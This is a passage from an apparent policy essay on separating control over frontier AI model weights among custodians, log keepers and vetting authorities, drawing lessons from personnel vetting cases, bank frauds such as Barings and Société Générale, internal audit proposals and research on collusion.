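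American law limits how a company may vet workers and applicants. An employer that buys a background report must get the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, with narrow exceptions such as some theft investigations. It also generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, which makes it risky to treat family abroad as a warning sign. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in Illinois and California, and equivalent screening for people who aren't American citizens, as unresolved problems.

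The law limits the decision much less. Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as race or protected whistleblowing. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers, but it may not cover a log administrator who objects to deleting a record. A developer that wants fair decisions will have to write most of the rules itself.

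### Two true cases and 150 false ones

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when hostile insiders are rare. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of them hostile, and its screen flags 80% of hostile people and 5% of honest ones.

- It flags 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 hostile insiders on average.
- It flags 0.05 × 2,997 ≈ 150 honest employees.

The probability that a flagged person is hostile is therefore

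2.4 / (2.4 + 149.85) ≈ 1.6%,

or about 1 in 63. The screen is still informative, since before it the chance was 1 in 1,000. But a company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 150 honest people to remove two spies, and would probably still employ the third.

In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies did a similar calculation for lie detectors. It found that if ten of 10,000 staff were spies, a test set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

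A second, independent check with the same accuracy would narrow the 152 people flagged to about nine, about two of them hostile and the rest innocent. The second check has to use different evidence. If the first screen wrongly flags an engineer for unexplained foreign payments and the second looks at the same payments, it will probably repeat the mistake.

This is the main reason for separating the investigator from the decider. An investigator's job is to pursue suspicions, and after three months on one engineer he may find it hard to believe that the payments came from a grandmother. His managers may also judge him by how many insiders he finds. A decider who hasn't built the case can start from the 1.6% and ask what evidence the investigator has added. He needs the whole file, including anything that favours the engineer, because an investigator who chooses what the decider sees largely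 makes the decision himself.

The separation is easy to test. If these rates are roughly right, a decider who upholds all 152 flags adds nothing. One who rejects them all may be just as careless, or under pressure not to lose staff.

False flags also accumulate. If errors were independent between rounds of screening, an honest employee would have a 23% chance of at least one flag in five rounds, because 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23. About 680 honest people in the company would then have a false flag on file. An executive who wanted to remove a critic might find that the critic already had one, and would only need to ask why nobody had followed it up.

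Screening applicants more strictly would solve only part of the problem. *I'm Sorry Dave* reports that most known insiders became threats after joining, and that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them. The 80% and 5% figures are invented, and an AI developer probably doesn't know its own figures, because it can't count the insiders it has missed.

### Oppenheimer and the chairman

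Kastner's precedent, the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, shows how a leader can defeat a procedure with several separate steps. Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and afterwards advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-member board heard the case the following spring and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission's general manager also recommended against restoring it. On 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one to uphold the removal.

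The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, influenced nearly every stage. He was a personal enemy of Oppenheimer and had disagreed with him over the hydrogen bomb. He helped choose the hearing board and the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer. He also received FBI reports based on wiretaps of Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading the FBI's file with the opposing lawyer, while Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see much of it. Strauss then cast one of the four votes.

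A board heard the evidence, an official made a recommendation and a commission decided, but all three had the same superior, who wanted a particular result. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision after finding that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules.

### Clearances revoked by presidential order

In March 2025 President Trump skipped the earlier steps. He ordered the head of every department and agency to revoke any active clearances held by a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers for decades. The ACLU of D.C. quotes the order in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid's lawyer later told an appeals court that his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law &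 Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. He argued that agencies normally examine a case first and involve the President only if necessary, but that here the President decided first and the agencies carried out his decision.

Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 a federal judge blocked the order as it applied to him. The government could draw on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that kept a civil service appeals board from reviewing the merits of a clearance denial. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge accepted that courts can't second-guess predictions about national security, but held that they can examine the procedure the government used. He found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients, which would violate the First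 Amendment, and that it probably denied him due process.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that the ruling joined four others from the same court, all in favour of law firms Trump had penalised. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge directed the defendants to reverse any clearance suspensions or revocations made under the order against the firm.

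The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the cases together in May 2026. One judge asked whether a future Democratic president could revoke the clearance of any lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision, and offered impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when a lawyer for the firms was still speculating about a divided opinion (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

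The rulings so far suggest that an outside court can check a leader's control over vetting, at least for people able to sue. They would help an AI company's employees much less, because the First Amendment and the right to due process restrain the government. An engineer whose chief executive revoked his access could not rely on them. He would need a contract or statute that gave him the right to reasons and an appeal.

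### The FBI's failure to catch Robert Hanssen

An agency that vets its own staff may also be too lenient with them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated how he had gone undetected for so long. In a summary published in 2003, the inspector general concluded that Hanssen wasn't exceptionally clever and blamed long-standing weaknesses in the bureau's counterintelligence work and internal security.

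The FBI never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or required a detailed financial disclosure during his 25-year career. Lie detectors are unreliable, as the National Academies' numbers show, but reviewing his finances might have raised questions about unexplained cash. Hanssen also searched the FBI's case database for signs that anyone was investigating him.

By the late 1990s the FBI knew that Moscow had a source somewhere in American intelligence. Its investigators concentrated on an innocent CIA officer, who spent more than a year on leave. The inspector general found that the bureau should have considered much more seriously whether the spy was one of its own.

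An AI developer's vetting authority therefore shouldn't investigate its own staff, and nobody under investigation should be able to search for their own case. The log keeper can help by reporting such searches to someone outside the vetting authority.

### Who vets the people in charge?

In this illustrative arrangement, the vetting authority clears custodians and log administrators, and an outside body clears the vetting authority's own staff. Somebody must then vet the outside body, and so on without end. A developer can limit the problem by giving the people at the end of the chain very little access. If vetting staff can't reach the weights or change the logs, a spy among them has to recruit somebody who can.

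The vetting authority could still do damage by choosing which custodians remain. If two of twelve custodians are conspiring and the second signer is picked at random, the one who signs first has only a 1 in 11 chance of getting the other. If the authority suspends the ten honest custodians, that becomes a certainty. Requiring another body's consent to suspend more than two custodians at a time would limit the chance to 1 in 9.

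Executives are harder to vet, since few people want to investigate the person who sets their pay. Governments often don't vet politicians. American presidents, members of Congress and British ministers get access to secrets because of the office they hold, and voters are supposed to judge whether they deserve it. Voters don't choose a chief executive, but his job doesn't require access to the weights, the logs or the personnel files. Refusing him access is more reliable than trying to establish that he would never misuse it.

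If an executive needs direct access for a particular task, he should meet the same criteria as anyone else with that level of access, and a body whose members he can't dismiss should decide. The vetting authority should also keep monitoring him, because his motives may change once he sees what the next model can do.

### Fast suspension, slow removal

A thief may need only hours to copy a model, so somebody must be able to suspend a suspect's access immediately. A single duty officer can do this on thin evidence, provided that the suspect stays on full pay and loses only sensitive access, and that a colleague can cover the work. The officer can withhold the grounds at first if revealing them would help the suspect destroy evidence, but should record them with the log keeper before or just after acting, so that nobody can substitute stronger grounds later.

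A flag from the first screen shouldn't be enough to suspend someone. If the company suspended all 152 people in the example for two weeks, it would lose 304 weeks of sensitive work, or nearly six person-years, and would alert any real spy that it was looking.

Suspensions also tend to last. Oppenheimer's continued for six months, almost until his contract ended. A developer could make each suspension lapse after, say, fourteen days unless someone other than the duty officer renews it. After one or two renewals, the vetting authority would have to restore access or begin removal proceedings.

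Permanent removal can take longer because the suspect no longer has access. Under an American executive order from 1995, a person who loses eligibility generally gets a written explanation, the documents behind it where security allows, a chance to reply with a lawyer's help, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency's head appoints the panel, which makes him a common superior, and can withhold these procedures by certifying that they would endanger national security. An AI developer could adopt the rest of the system, but it should have someone other than a common superior choose the panel and give nobody the power to cancel a hearing.

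A panel that considers only whether the evidence meets the criteria may miss retaliation, because a critic may have in fact broken a rule. The panel should also ask whether the vetting authority ignored the same lapse in other people. The US government provides a separate route for complaints of retaliation. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists a 2022 directive on appellate review of retaliation in decisions about clearances and access.

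A custodian may need a right to appeal dismissal as well as the loss of a clearance. If a custodian at an AI company won back his clearance but not his job, the executive who wanted him out would still have succeeded. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals over diversity-related assignments, as Law360 reports in *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to review that decision.

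Some evidence, such as the exact pattern that triggers an alarm, will be too sensitive to show the employee. An independent representative with the right clearance could read it and challenge it on the employee's behalf. The panel also needs the power to restore access itself, and a deadline. The decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance was annulled 68 years later, 55 years after his death.

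## What banks have learned from separating duties

Banks were separating duties long before AI model weights existed. When the separation fails, someone usually has to explain what happened to the money, and some of those explanations are detailed enough to help an AI developer.

### One trade, three departments

Suppose, for illustration, that a trader buys 100,000 shares at €50 each from another bank.

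1. The trader agrees the price and enters the purchase in his bank's trading system.
2. Settlement staff check the details with the other bank, pay the €5 million and take delivery of the shares.
3. Risk controllers value the shares independently, add them to the trader's other holdings, and compare the total with his limit.

Bankers call the traders the front office and the settlement staff the back office. Many banks also have a middle office, which records trades and checks traders' daily profits.

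The trader can commit the bank to a purchase but can't pay for it. Settlement staff can pay, but only for a trade that someone else made, and risk controllers can neither trade nor pay. Much of the protection comes from outside the bank, though, because the other bank will tell settlement staff that it sold nothing if the trader invents a purchase, and will ask for its €5 million if he hides a real one.

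### Barings and the unheeded audit

Nick Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of the London merchant bank Barings, in 1992. He was its general manager and head trader, and he also ran its back office. The bank had authorised him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and put the losses in secret accounts.

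The British government published the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) that July, and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised it for Parliament the same day. According to his statement in Hansard (1995), the hidden loss grew from more than £20 million at the end of 1993 to more than £200 million a year later, and stood at £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing the trading positions. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million.

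Internal auditors had spotted the problem in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office. Barings didn't make the change, and Leeson did most of the damage in the six months after the recommendation.

London had another chance to catch Leeson when he asked for cash. Traders have to keep paying the exchange while their futures positions are losing, and falsifying his own company's books didn't change what he owed. According to Clarke, London sent the money without any independent check on his requests. Managers thought they were lending clients more than £300 million to trade with, against collateral of about £31 million, and didn't ask why.

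An AI developer can easily repeat the mistake of agreeing with an audit finding without acting on it. If auditors find that an engineer can both copy weights and delete logs, the company remains exposed until somebody removes one of those permissions. The board should ask for the date of that removal.

### Société Générale and the accepted explanations

Separate divisions handled trading, settlement and risk control at the French bank Société Générale. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader who had previously worked in the middle office, still lost the bank €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains how the loss happened.

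Kerviel bought or sold stock-index futures in enormous quantities and then entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction. His desk's risk limit of €125 million applied to its net position, so an invented sale of the same size as a real purchase made the two appear to cancel out. Confirming an invented trade with the other party would have exposed it, so he cancelled these trades before they could be checked and entered new ones. He favoured trades with a distant start date, which banks usually confirm only a few days before they start. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

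Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a position of €49 billion. The bank discovered it on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. He had also been hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion from 2007, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

The control staff had mostly done what their procedures required. The inspectors found only three lapses where following the procedures might have revealed the fraud. When staff noticed anomalies and asked about them, Kerviel lied, sometimes producing a forged email, or altered the trade so that the anomaly disappeared. Staff generally didn't verify his answers or inform their superiors, and the procedures didn't require them to. A press report, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, puts the number of alerts at 93.

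In November 2007 the Eurex futures exchange wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading, and in one question it mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The bank's compliance staff asked Kerviel's manager to check his explanation, but the manager didn't react. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that, according to the French government, the bank had received a warning about its controls the year before.

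Kerviel's trading assistant may have knowingly helped him. The assistant worked for the operations division, not for the traders, and was supposed to provide the first check on Kerviel. He had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and had emailed Kerviel a figure for the hidden profit that was within about €23 million of the one the inspectors later reconstructed. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but couldn't question the assistant, and left the matter to the courts, which convicted only Kerviel.

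On paper, this arrangement would satisfy a rule like NIST's AC-5, but it did not require anyone to check Kerviel's explanations against evidence from someone else. A log keeper could make the same mistake by flagging an unexpected copy of a model, asking the custodian about it and closing the alert when he replies that it was a routine migration. The log keeper should close it only after someone else, such as the manager of the destination cluster, has confirmed that the copy arrived and that someone had asked for it.

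The bank also had no controls over cancelled trades, and it checked some accounting adjustments only at the end of the month, so Kerviel used those adjustments between checks. An engineer could likewise raise a limit on outgoing data for three hours and restore it before the weekly review. The log keeper should examine temporary changes as closely as permanent ones.

### The three lines model

Many banks organise their controls in three "lines of defence", a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, describe it:

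- The first line is the business itself. Traders and sales managers run the basic controls on their own transactions, because they know the work best.
- Risk management, compliance, finance and the back office form the second line, which sets requirements for the business and monitors whether it meets them.
- Internal audit, the third line, periodically examines the other two and reports to senior management and the board.

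In an AI company, the custodian's engineers would be in the first line. The log keeper and vetting authority would do second-line work, but each would also hold a power of its own, which a bank's compliance department usually lacks.

The model works poorly when the second line depends on the first, as happened at Wells Fargo. Staff in the American bank's retail division, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers hadn't authorised. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how risk management was split among the bank's businesses. The retail division's chief risk officer answered mainly to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and only secondarily to the bank's central risk staff. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, could not order a business to do anything, so he could only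 try to "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt.

He also relied on Tolstedt's division for information. In September 2012 a senior regional manager told him that the sales goals were unrealistic, and he attended a meeting of her staff. Tolstedt then told the manager to stop talking to him and to "toe the line". The directors concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept from the board the number of staff dismissed over sales practices. In May 2015 a board committee heard of 230 dismissals. The true number since 2011 was about 5,300. The board learned this only in September 2016, when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney.

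Those dismissals are relevant to a vetting authority because managers blamed individual rule-breakers and kept the targets that had encouraged them. An AI company could make the same mistake if it revoked the clearance of every engineer who bypassed a slow approval system without fixing the system.

Internal audit didn't make up for the weak second line. Shared Assessments, an industry group for risk managers, notes that auditors rated the retail division's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014, and still "satisfactory" in March 2016. The directors found that the auditors had information about the sales problem but didn't think looking for the cause was part of their job.

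This account comes from a board with its own reputation to protect, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report largely ignored the directors' responsibility. The report does list three things the board should have done better, including centralising risk management earlier. The bank moved 4,100 risk staff from the businesses to the central risk organisation in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year.

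### Would a fourth line help?

Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in the model:

- The first line earns its bonuses from revenue, so its staff have a reason to neglect controls.
- The second line may report to the board formally but deal with senior managers every day, and gradually come to share their views.
- Second-line staff are often paid less and have less experience than the people they check, which makes it hard to challenge a confident trader.
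- Internal audit may misjudge where the risks lie or act too late. At the Swiss bank UBS, auditors found weaknesses on a desk trading American mortgage securities but took months to finish their report.

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of defence made up of external auditors and bank supervisors. These bodies already examine banks, but Arndorfer and Minto want them to have a defined place in the control system and to exchange information regularly with internal audit. They warn that poor information flows could cause new problems and that extra disclosure might make the parties behave worse. A post on the RENFORCE Blog (2016) repeated the case for a fourth line.

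Barings is awkward evidence for Arndorfer and Minto's proposal to count external auditors and supervisors among a bank's defences. Both the external auditors in Singapore and the Bank of England missed the fraud. The auditors had judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory while Leeson ran both sides of the business, and the Bank had informally relaxed its limit on large exposures for Barings and took almost two years to reimpose it. Arndorfer and Minto would answer that closer contact with internal audit might have helped, and they may be right, since Barings' internal auditors had found the central problem. But a supervisor who counts as part of a bank's defences may find it harder to say that those defences have failed.

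The industry has mostly kept three lines and argued about how to run them. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a paper from the consultancy Oliver Wyman published at about the time of Arndorfer and Minto's proposal, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues called the model sound and blamed its problems on half-hearted adoption. The trade-press article *The three lines of defence* reports that banks have had to revise the model almost constantly. Many put risk controllers into the first line, which proved costly and made that line top-heavy, and some then added intermediate lines. FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body for wholesale financial markets, still uses the three lines to examine risk management.

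For an AI developer, the number of lines of defence matters less than who can punish the people in each. If the chief executive sets the log keeper's bonus, he can still cut it after the company adds a fourth department under him.

### Reporting lines, dismissal and leave

Banks protect their auditors by letting the head of internal audit report directly to the board or its audit committee, and meet them without senior managers present. This protects auditors less if the chief executive also chairs the board, as John Stumpf did at Wells Fargo until October 2016. The bank has since separated the two jobs. An AI developer should therefore have its head of audit report directly to a committee of directors who don't work for the company.

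Chief risk officers need protection too, because a chief executive who can't silence one may try to replace him. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that the board or its risk committee approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer. It also said the bank should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A developer could apply the same rule to the heads of the log keeper and the vetting authority. The rule would also need to cover their pay and budgets, or an executive could weaken the log keeper by cutting its staff and funding without dismissing its head.

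A cheaper practice is mandatory leave. American bank regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive jobs spend at least two consecutive weeks away each year, with no ability to work remotely, while someone else does their work. Many frauds need constant attention. Kerviel, for example, had to keep cancelling fictitious trades and inventing replacements. A stand-in would probably have received a puzzling call about one of these trades within days. Kerviel's managers raised his reluctance to take leave four times, but they accepted his explanations and didn't make him go.

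A developer can put a custodian on leave for two weeks, suspend his credentials, and have a colleague handle his approvals and alerts. The colleague might discover an account that nobody recognises, or an alarm that the custodian has been silencing regularly. Log administrators should take the same leave, because someone who has to delete a new entry every day to hide something can't do it without credentials. But leave is unlikely to expose a custodian who copied the weights once and has done nothing suspicious since.

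### Why stolen weights are harder to notice than stolen money

If someone steals £10 million from a bank, the bank's accounts stop matching either its cash or another institution's records, and the thief has to keep hiding the difference. Copying a model creates no such difference, because the original stays where it was and no counterparty is waiting for payment. Leeson's losses eventually came to light when they bankrupted his employer, but a developer might never learn that someone had copied its weights.

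Network counters and records of computing time can partly replace the missing counterparty, provided the custodian doesn't run them. Changing the weights resembles bank fraud more than copying them does, because the changed file no longer matches the log keeper's hash.

Banks can rely on detecting some problems afterwards because they can often limit the damage. Société Générale took a heavy loss when it sold a €49 billion position in three days, but the sale stopped the loss from growing. A developer can't recover a stolen copy of its model weights, so it should put more effort into approvals before a copy leaves the enclave and rely less on the after-the-fact checks that make up much of a bank's control system.

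Banks also face authorities who can compel answers. Société Générale reported in February 2008 that French magistrates had opened criminal proceedings on 28 January, eight days after the bank discovered Kerviel's position, and that the securities regulator had begun an inquiry. A bank that defies its supervisor can lose its licence. AI developers generally don't need a licence to train a model, although the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from them and evaluate some of their models. An AI company that copied a bank's internal structure would still lack much of the outside pressure that makes bank managers take it seriously.

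### Internal audit for AI companies

The most detailed proposal for bringing the third line to AI developers is *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that they are managing systemic risks adequately. Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue that an internal audit function reporting to the board could provide this assurance. In December 2025 they saw little evidence that existing outside checks on AI companies extended to company-wide governance and controls.

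The auditors could examine three levels: the models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the systems around them, and the company's governance. At the second level, which includes access controls, logging and the protection of weights, they would test whether logs capture the relevant events and whether anyone acts on alerts, the step that failed at Société Générale. At the governance level, they would examine who can make or override decisions and whether warnings reach the board. The paper warns against auditing governance alone, since a company can have excellent policies and still leave a known flaw unfixed.

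It compares three ways to staff the function:

| Staffing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company, and sensitive data stays inside | Outsiders may doubt its independence |
| In-house head with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Needs clear roles and secure ways to share information |
| Fully outsourced | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Exposes the most sensitive data, and the provider may also sell the company other services |

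Gomez and colleagues favour the middle option, partly because the head of audit could keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company. They give the example of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. For detailed assumptions, METR relied mainly on the company's answers instead of inspecting the underlying evidence. That protects secrets, but it means the company under review supplied the answers, as Kerviel did when he was questioned. METR did rate where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, and readers of any such review should look for those ratings.

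How often to audit is another trade-off. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but the paper cites an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could be released before anyone revisits a finding. Quarterly audits would take engineers and safety staff away from their work. The paper suggests using them only for the riskiest areas or after serious incidents, with one-off reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems. Automated checks could run continuously on system controls where findings go out of date quickly, though someone would then have to audit the automation. A good early use would be a nightly check that no employee can both copy weights and delete records.

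Auditors normally expect unrestricted access to information, but granting it at an AI company would create a new group of insiders. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, tiered permissions and monitored sessions that expire. If the company still refuses access, they want the auditors to say openly that they can give only limited assurance.

The paper puts model weights and system logs in the same category of highly sensitive technical information. An auditor testing the division of powers needs the logs, permission lists and approval records, but doesn't need to open the weights. He could load a dummy file the size of a model into the enclave, try to copy it out with one approval instead of two, and see who contacts him about the attempt.

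## Collusion, capture and shared dependence

An auditor can use a dummy file to test whether one engineer can copy a model alone, but this test can't show whether a second engineer would approve the copy as a favour, or whether one fault could mislead everyone who is supposed to check the copy. Either problem would defeat the separation of control even if every permission were correct.

### Three failures or one?

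Suppose an abuse requires the custodian, the log keeper and the vetting authority all to fail, and each has a 5% chance of being corruptible in a given year. If those chances are independent, the joint probability is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

That is once in 8,000 years. Now add a 1% chance of a single cause that compromises all three, such as a flaw in software they share. The probability becomes

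0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1.01%.

That is about once a century, some 80 times more often. The inputs are illustrative, so the results aren't an estimate for any real company. They do show, more generally, how much the tiny first figure depends on assuming independence.

An auditor who examined one body at a time would barely notice the shared cause, because it raises each body's risk only from 5% to about 6%. Improving each body separately would also achieve little. If all three halved their own 5% risk, the total risk would fall from 1.012% to 1.002%, whereas halving the shared risk would reduce it to 0.51%.

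Bodies can also fail together if their members collude. The size of the smallest sufficient coalition is the number of people who would have to agree, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to persuade them.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

Economists usually model collusion as a trade. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) has three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how easy the job is, and profits while it stays hidden. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can suppress but not forge, so the agent may offer him part of the profit to keep quiet. To prevent the deal, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay for silence.

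Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators whom the government cannot assume to be honest. They found that splitting the supervisor's tasks and monitoring among several regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent.

Suppose an engineer expects to gain $1 million from an illicit copy of a model, and disguising a bribe uses up 30% of the bribe. If one supervisor holds both the network counter and the approval records, he could keep $700,000 for hiding what they show, so the company must offer him at least that much to report it.

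Now suppose one supervisor holds the counter and another holds the approval records. Either record can expose the copy, though neither always will. The first supervisor has proof, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that the second has it too and will report it. The engineer pays only if the copy stays hidden, so the first supervisor's expected bribe is 40% of $700,000, or $280,000, and a much smaller reward will now beat it.

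This works only while each supervisor expects the other to be honest. If both have proof and each expects the other to keep quiet, the engineer can split his $1 million between them. Each would receive $350,000 after the waste, more than a $280,000 reward. To rule this out, the company would have to offer each of them over $350,000. It would still save money whenever only one had proof.

Each supervisor must also be unsure what the other has found. If the first knew that the second had nothing, he could hold out for the full $700,000. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, argues more generally that a government can choose what information each regulator gets, and that regulators who know different things find it harder to collude. A developer therefore has a reason to stop the log keeper and the vetting authority from browsing each other's open inquiries. But keeping the files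 separate may mean missing a spy whom a combined file would reveal.

Laffont acknowledges that the theory's main weakness is its assumption that separated regulators won't collude. If they collude perfectly, separating them is no better than having one regulator. He also warns against having two supervisors supervise each other, since they can trade favours with almost no difficulty. A three-way design can easily create such a pair. If the vetting authority clears the log administrators and the log keeper reports on searches by vetting staff, each body could overlook the other's misconduct in return for the same favour. The developer could send the log keeper's reports to an outside reviewer whom neither body vets.

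Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, found that the saving from separating corruptible regulators is worth the loss of coordination when the projects they regulate are large, which would seem to favour separation for frontier models. But conditions at AI developers may make separation hard to maintain. Laffont and Mathieu Meleu found that most of the features that made separating regulators more valuable in developing countries also made separation more expensive to protect against collusion. Frontier developers have a similar shortage of qualified supervisors, many of whom have worked together before.

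Economists have also argued that dividing control can make corruption worse. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Corruption* (1993) pointed out that when several officials can each block a permit, each may demand his own bribe, and the total can exceed what a single corrupt official would charge. Laffont replies that this leaves out how the government can respond. A higher total is welcome when someone seeks an illicit copy of the weights, but when the request is legitimate, each of the three bodies with a veto can still demand something in return for approval.

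The theory's largest gap for an AI company is that its models support separation much less well against a dishonest leader than against dishonest staff. Tirole assumes an honest principal who pays the rewards. If the chief executive is the principal and also wants the illicit copy, he has no reason to pay anyone for exposing it. Laffont also considers governments that serve their own interests, but finds no general answer about whether dividing authority reduces capture in that case.

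### Favours without a bribe

An agent can pay a supervisor to stop looking for evidence, as well as to hide it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) models both deals. At an AI company, an engineer might arrange for a log administrator to leave a noisy alarm switched off for a week. The administrator would then have no evidence to suppress and could truthfully say he saw nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel found that a principal can ignore deals to stop looking when monitoring readily produces information, so automatic recording should help, provided no administrator can switch it off alone.

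A company can also reward a regulator legally, by hiring him after he leaves office. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) starts from the problem that a regulator can't enforce the promise of a bribe, and so may refuse one. A job offer after he leaves office solves this problem for the company, because it can reward him openly and his successors will notice that it rewards regulators who accommodate it. This is one route to capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the people he supervises.

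Anyone able to run an independent log of weight access could probably earn more at a frontier developer. Even without a bribe, they may worry that asking awkward questions will hurt their chances of being hired there. Separating the log keeper from the vetting authority doesn't help much if the staff of both hope to work for the same company. A waiting period before such moves would weaken the incentive, but it would also put off some good applicants. Publishing where former staff go is easier, but on De Chiara and Schwarz's reasoning it might make current staff more aware of the jobs they could get.

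### Do two people cheat less than one?

Psychologists have found that people can collude without having to find each other, agree on a price or trust each other to pay. The economic models assume that collusion is difficult because it requires all three.

In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people play a dice game. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros. If they differed, neither received anything.

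Honest pairs would report a match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported one about 82% of the time. The figure was about 55% when one person did both rolls alone and about 42% when only the other player gained from the lie. The players could not bargain, but a false report of a six from A was enough to invite B to lie. Lying fell by nearly the same amount whichever player's incentives were changed so that the two no longer gained together.

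Jan Schikora tested the four-eyes principle, the usual European name for requiring two people to decide, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011). He used a standard bribery game in which one participant can send money to another, who plays an official, and the official can return the favour with a decision that harms other participants. In some sessions one person played the official, and in others two people had to decide together. Corrupt behaviour increased when two people decided. Schikora also analysed the pairs' messages and found that arguments about profit displaced arguments about the people who would be harmed.

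Researchers disagree about why people lie more in groups. Weisel and Shalvi's results suggest that a shared gain matters a great deal. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig also found that people lied more in groups than alone, but the increase was about the same whether or not the members' pay was linked. They attributed it mainly to conversation within the group, which let members discover that others were willing to lie. Weisel and Shalvi's players could not talk this way. Quite possibly either a shared gain or a private conversation is enough to increase lying.

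Laboratory experiments in which students lie for a few euros may not predict how custodians of model weights would behave. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a statistical review of such experiments, combined 123 samples with nearly 11,000 participants. People lied together more when the money was better, which is a bad sign for anything as valuable as a frontier model. But they lied less in field studies than in laboratories, less when a third party suffered, and less when they were older. Unlike participants in experiments, custodians would also face prison and have passed background checks, so fewer than 82% of them should be expected to cheat.

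The experiments give reason to doubt that a second signature adds protection regardless of who provides it. They also suggest avoiding signers who would all benefit from overlooking the same problem, such as custodians and log administrators who all hold shares in the developer or all receive a bonus when a model ships on time. A private channel in which a requester can persuade an approver is also a risk. The requester could instead make the case in the access system, where the log keeper records it.

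### Fraud losses and the number of culprits

Real cases involve larger sums. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases.

| Number of perpetrators | Median loss |
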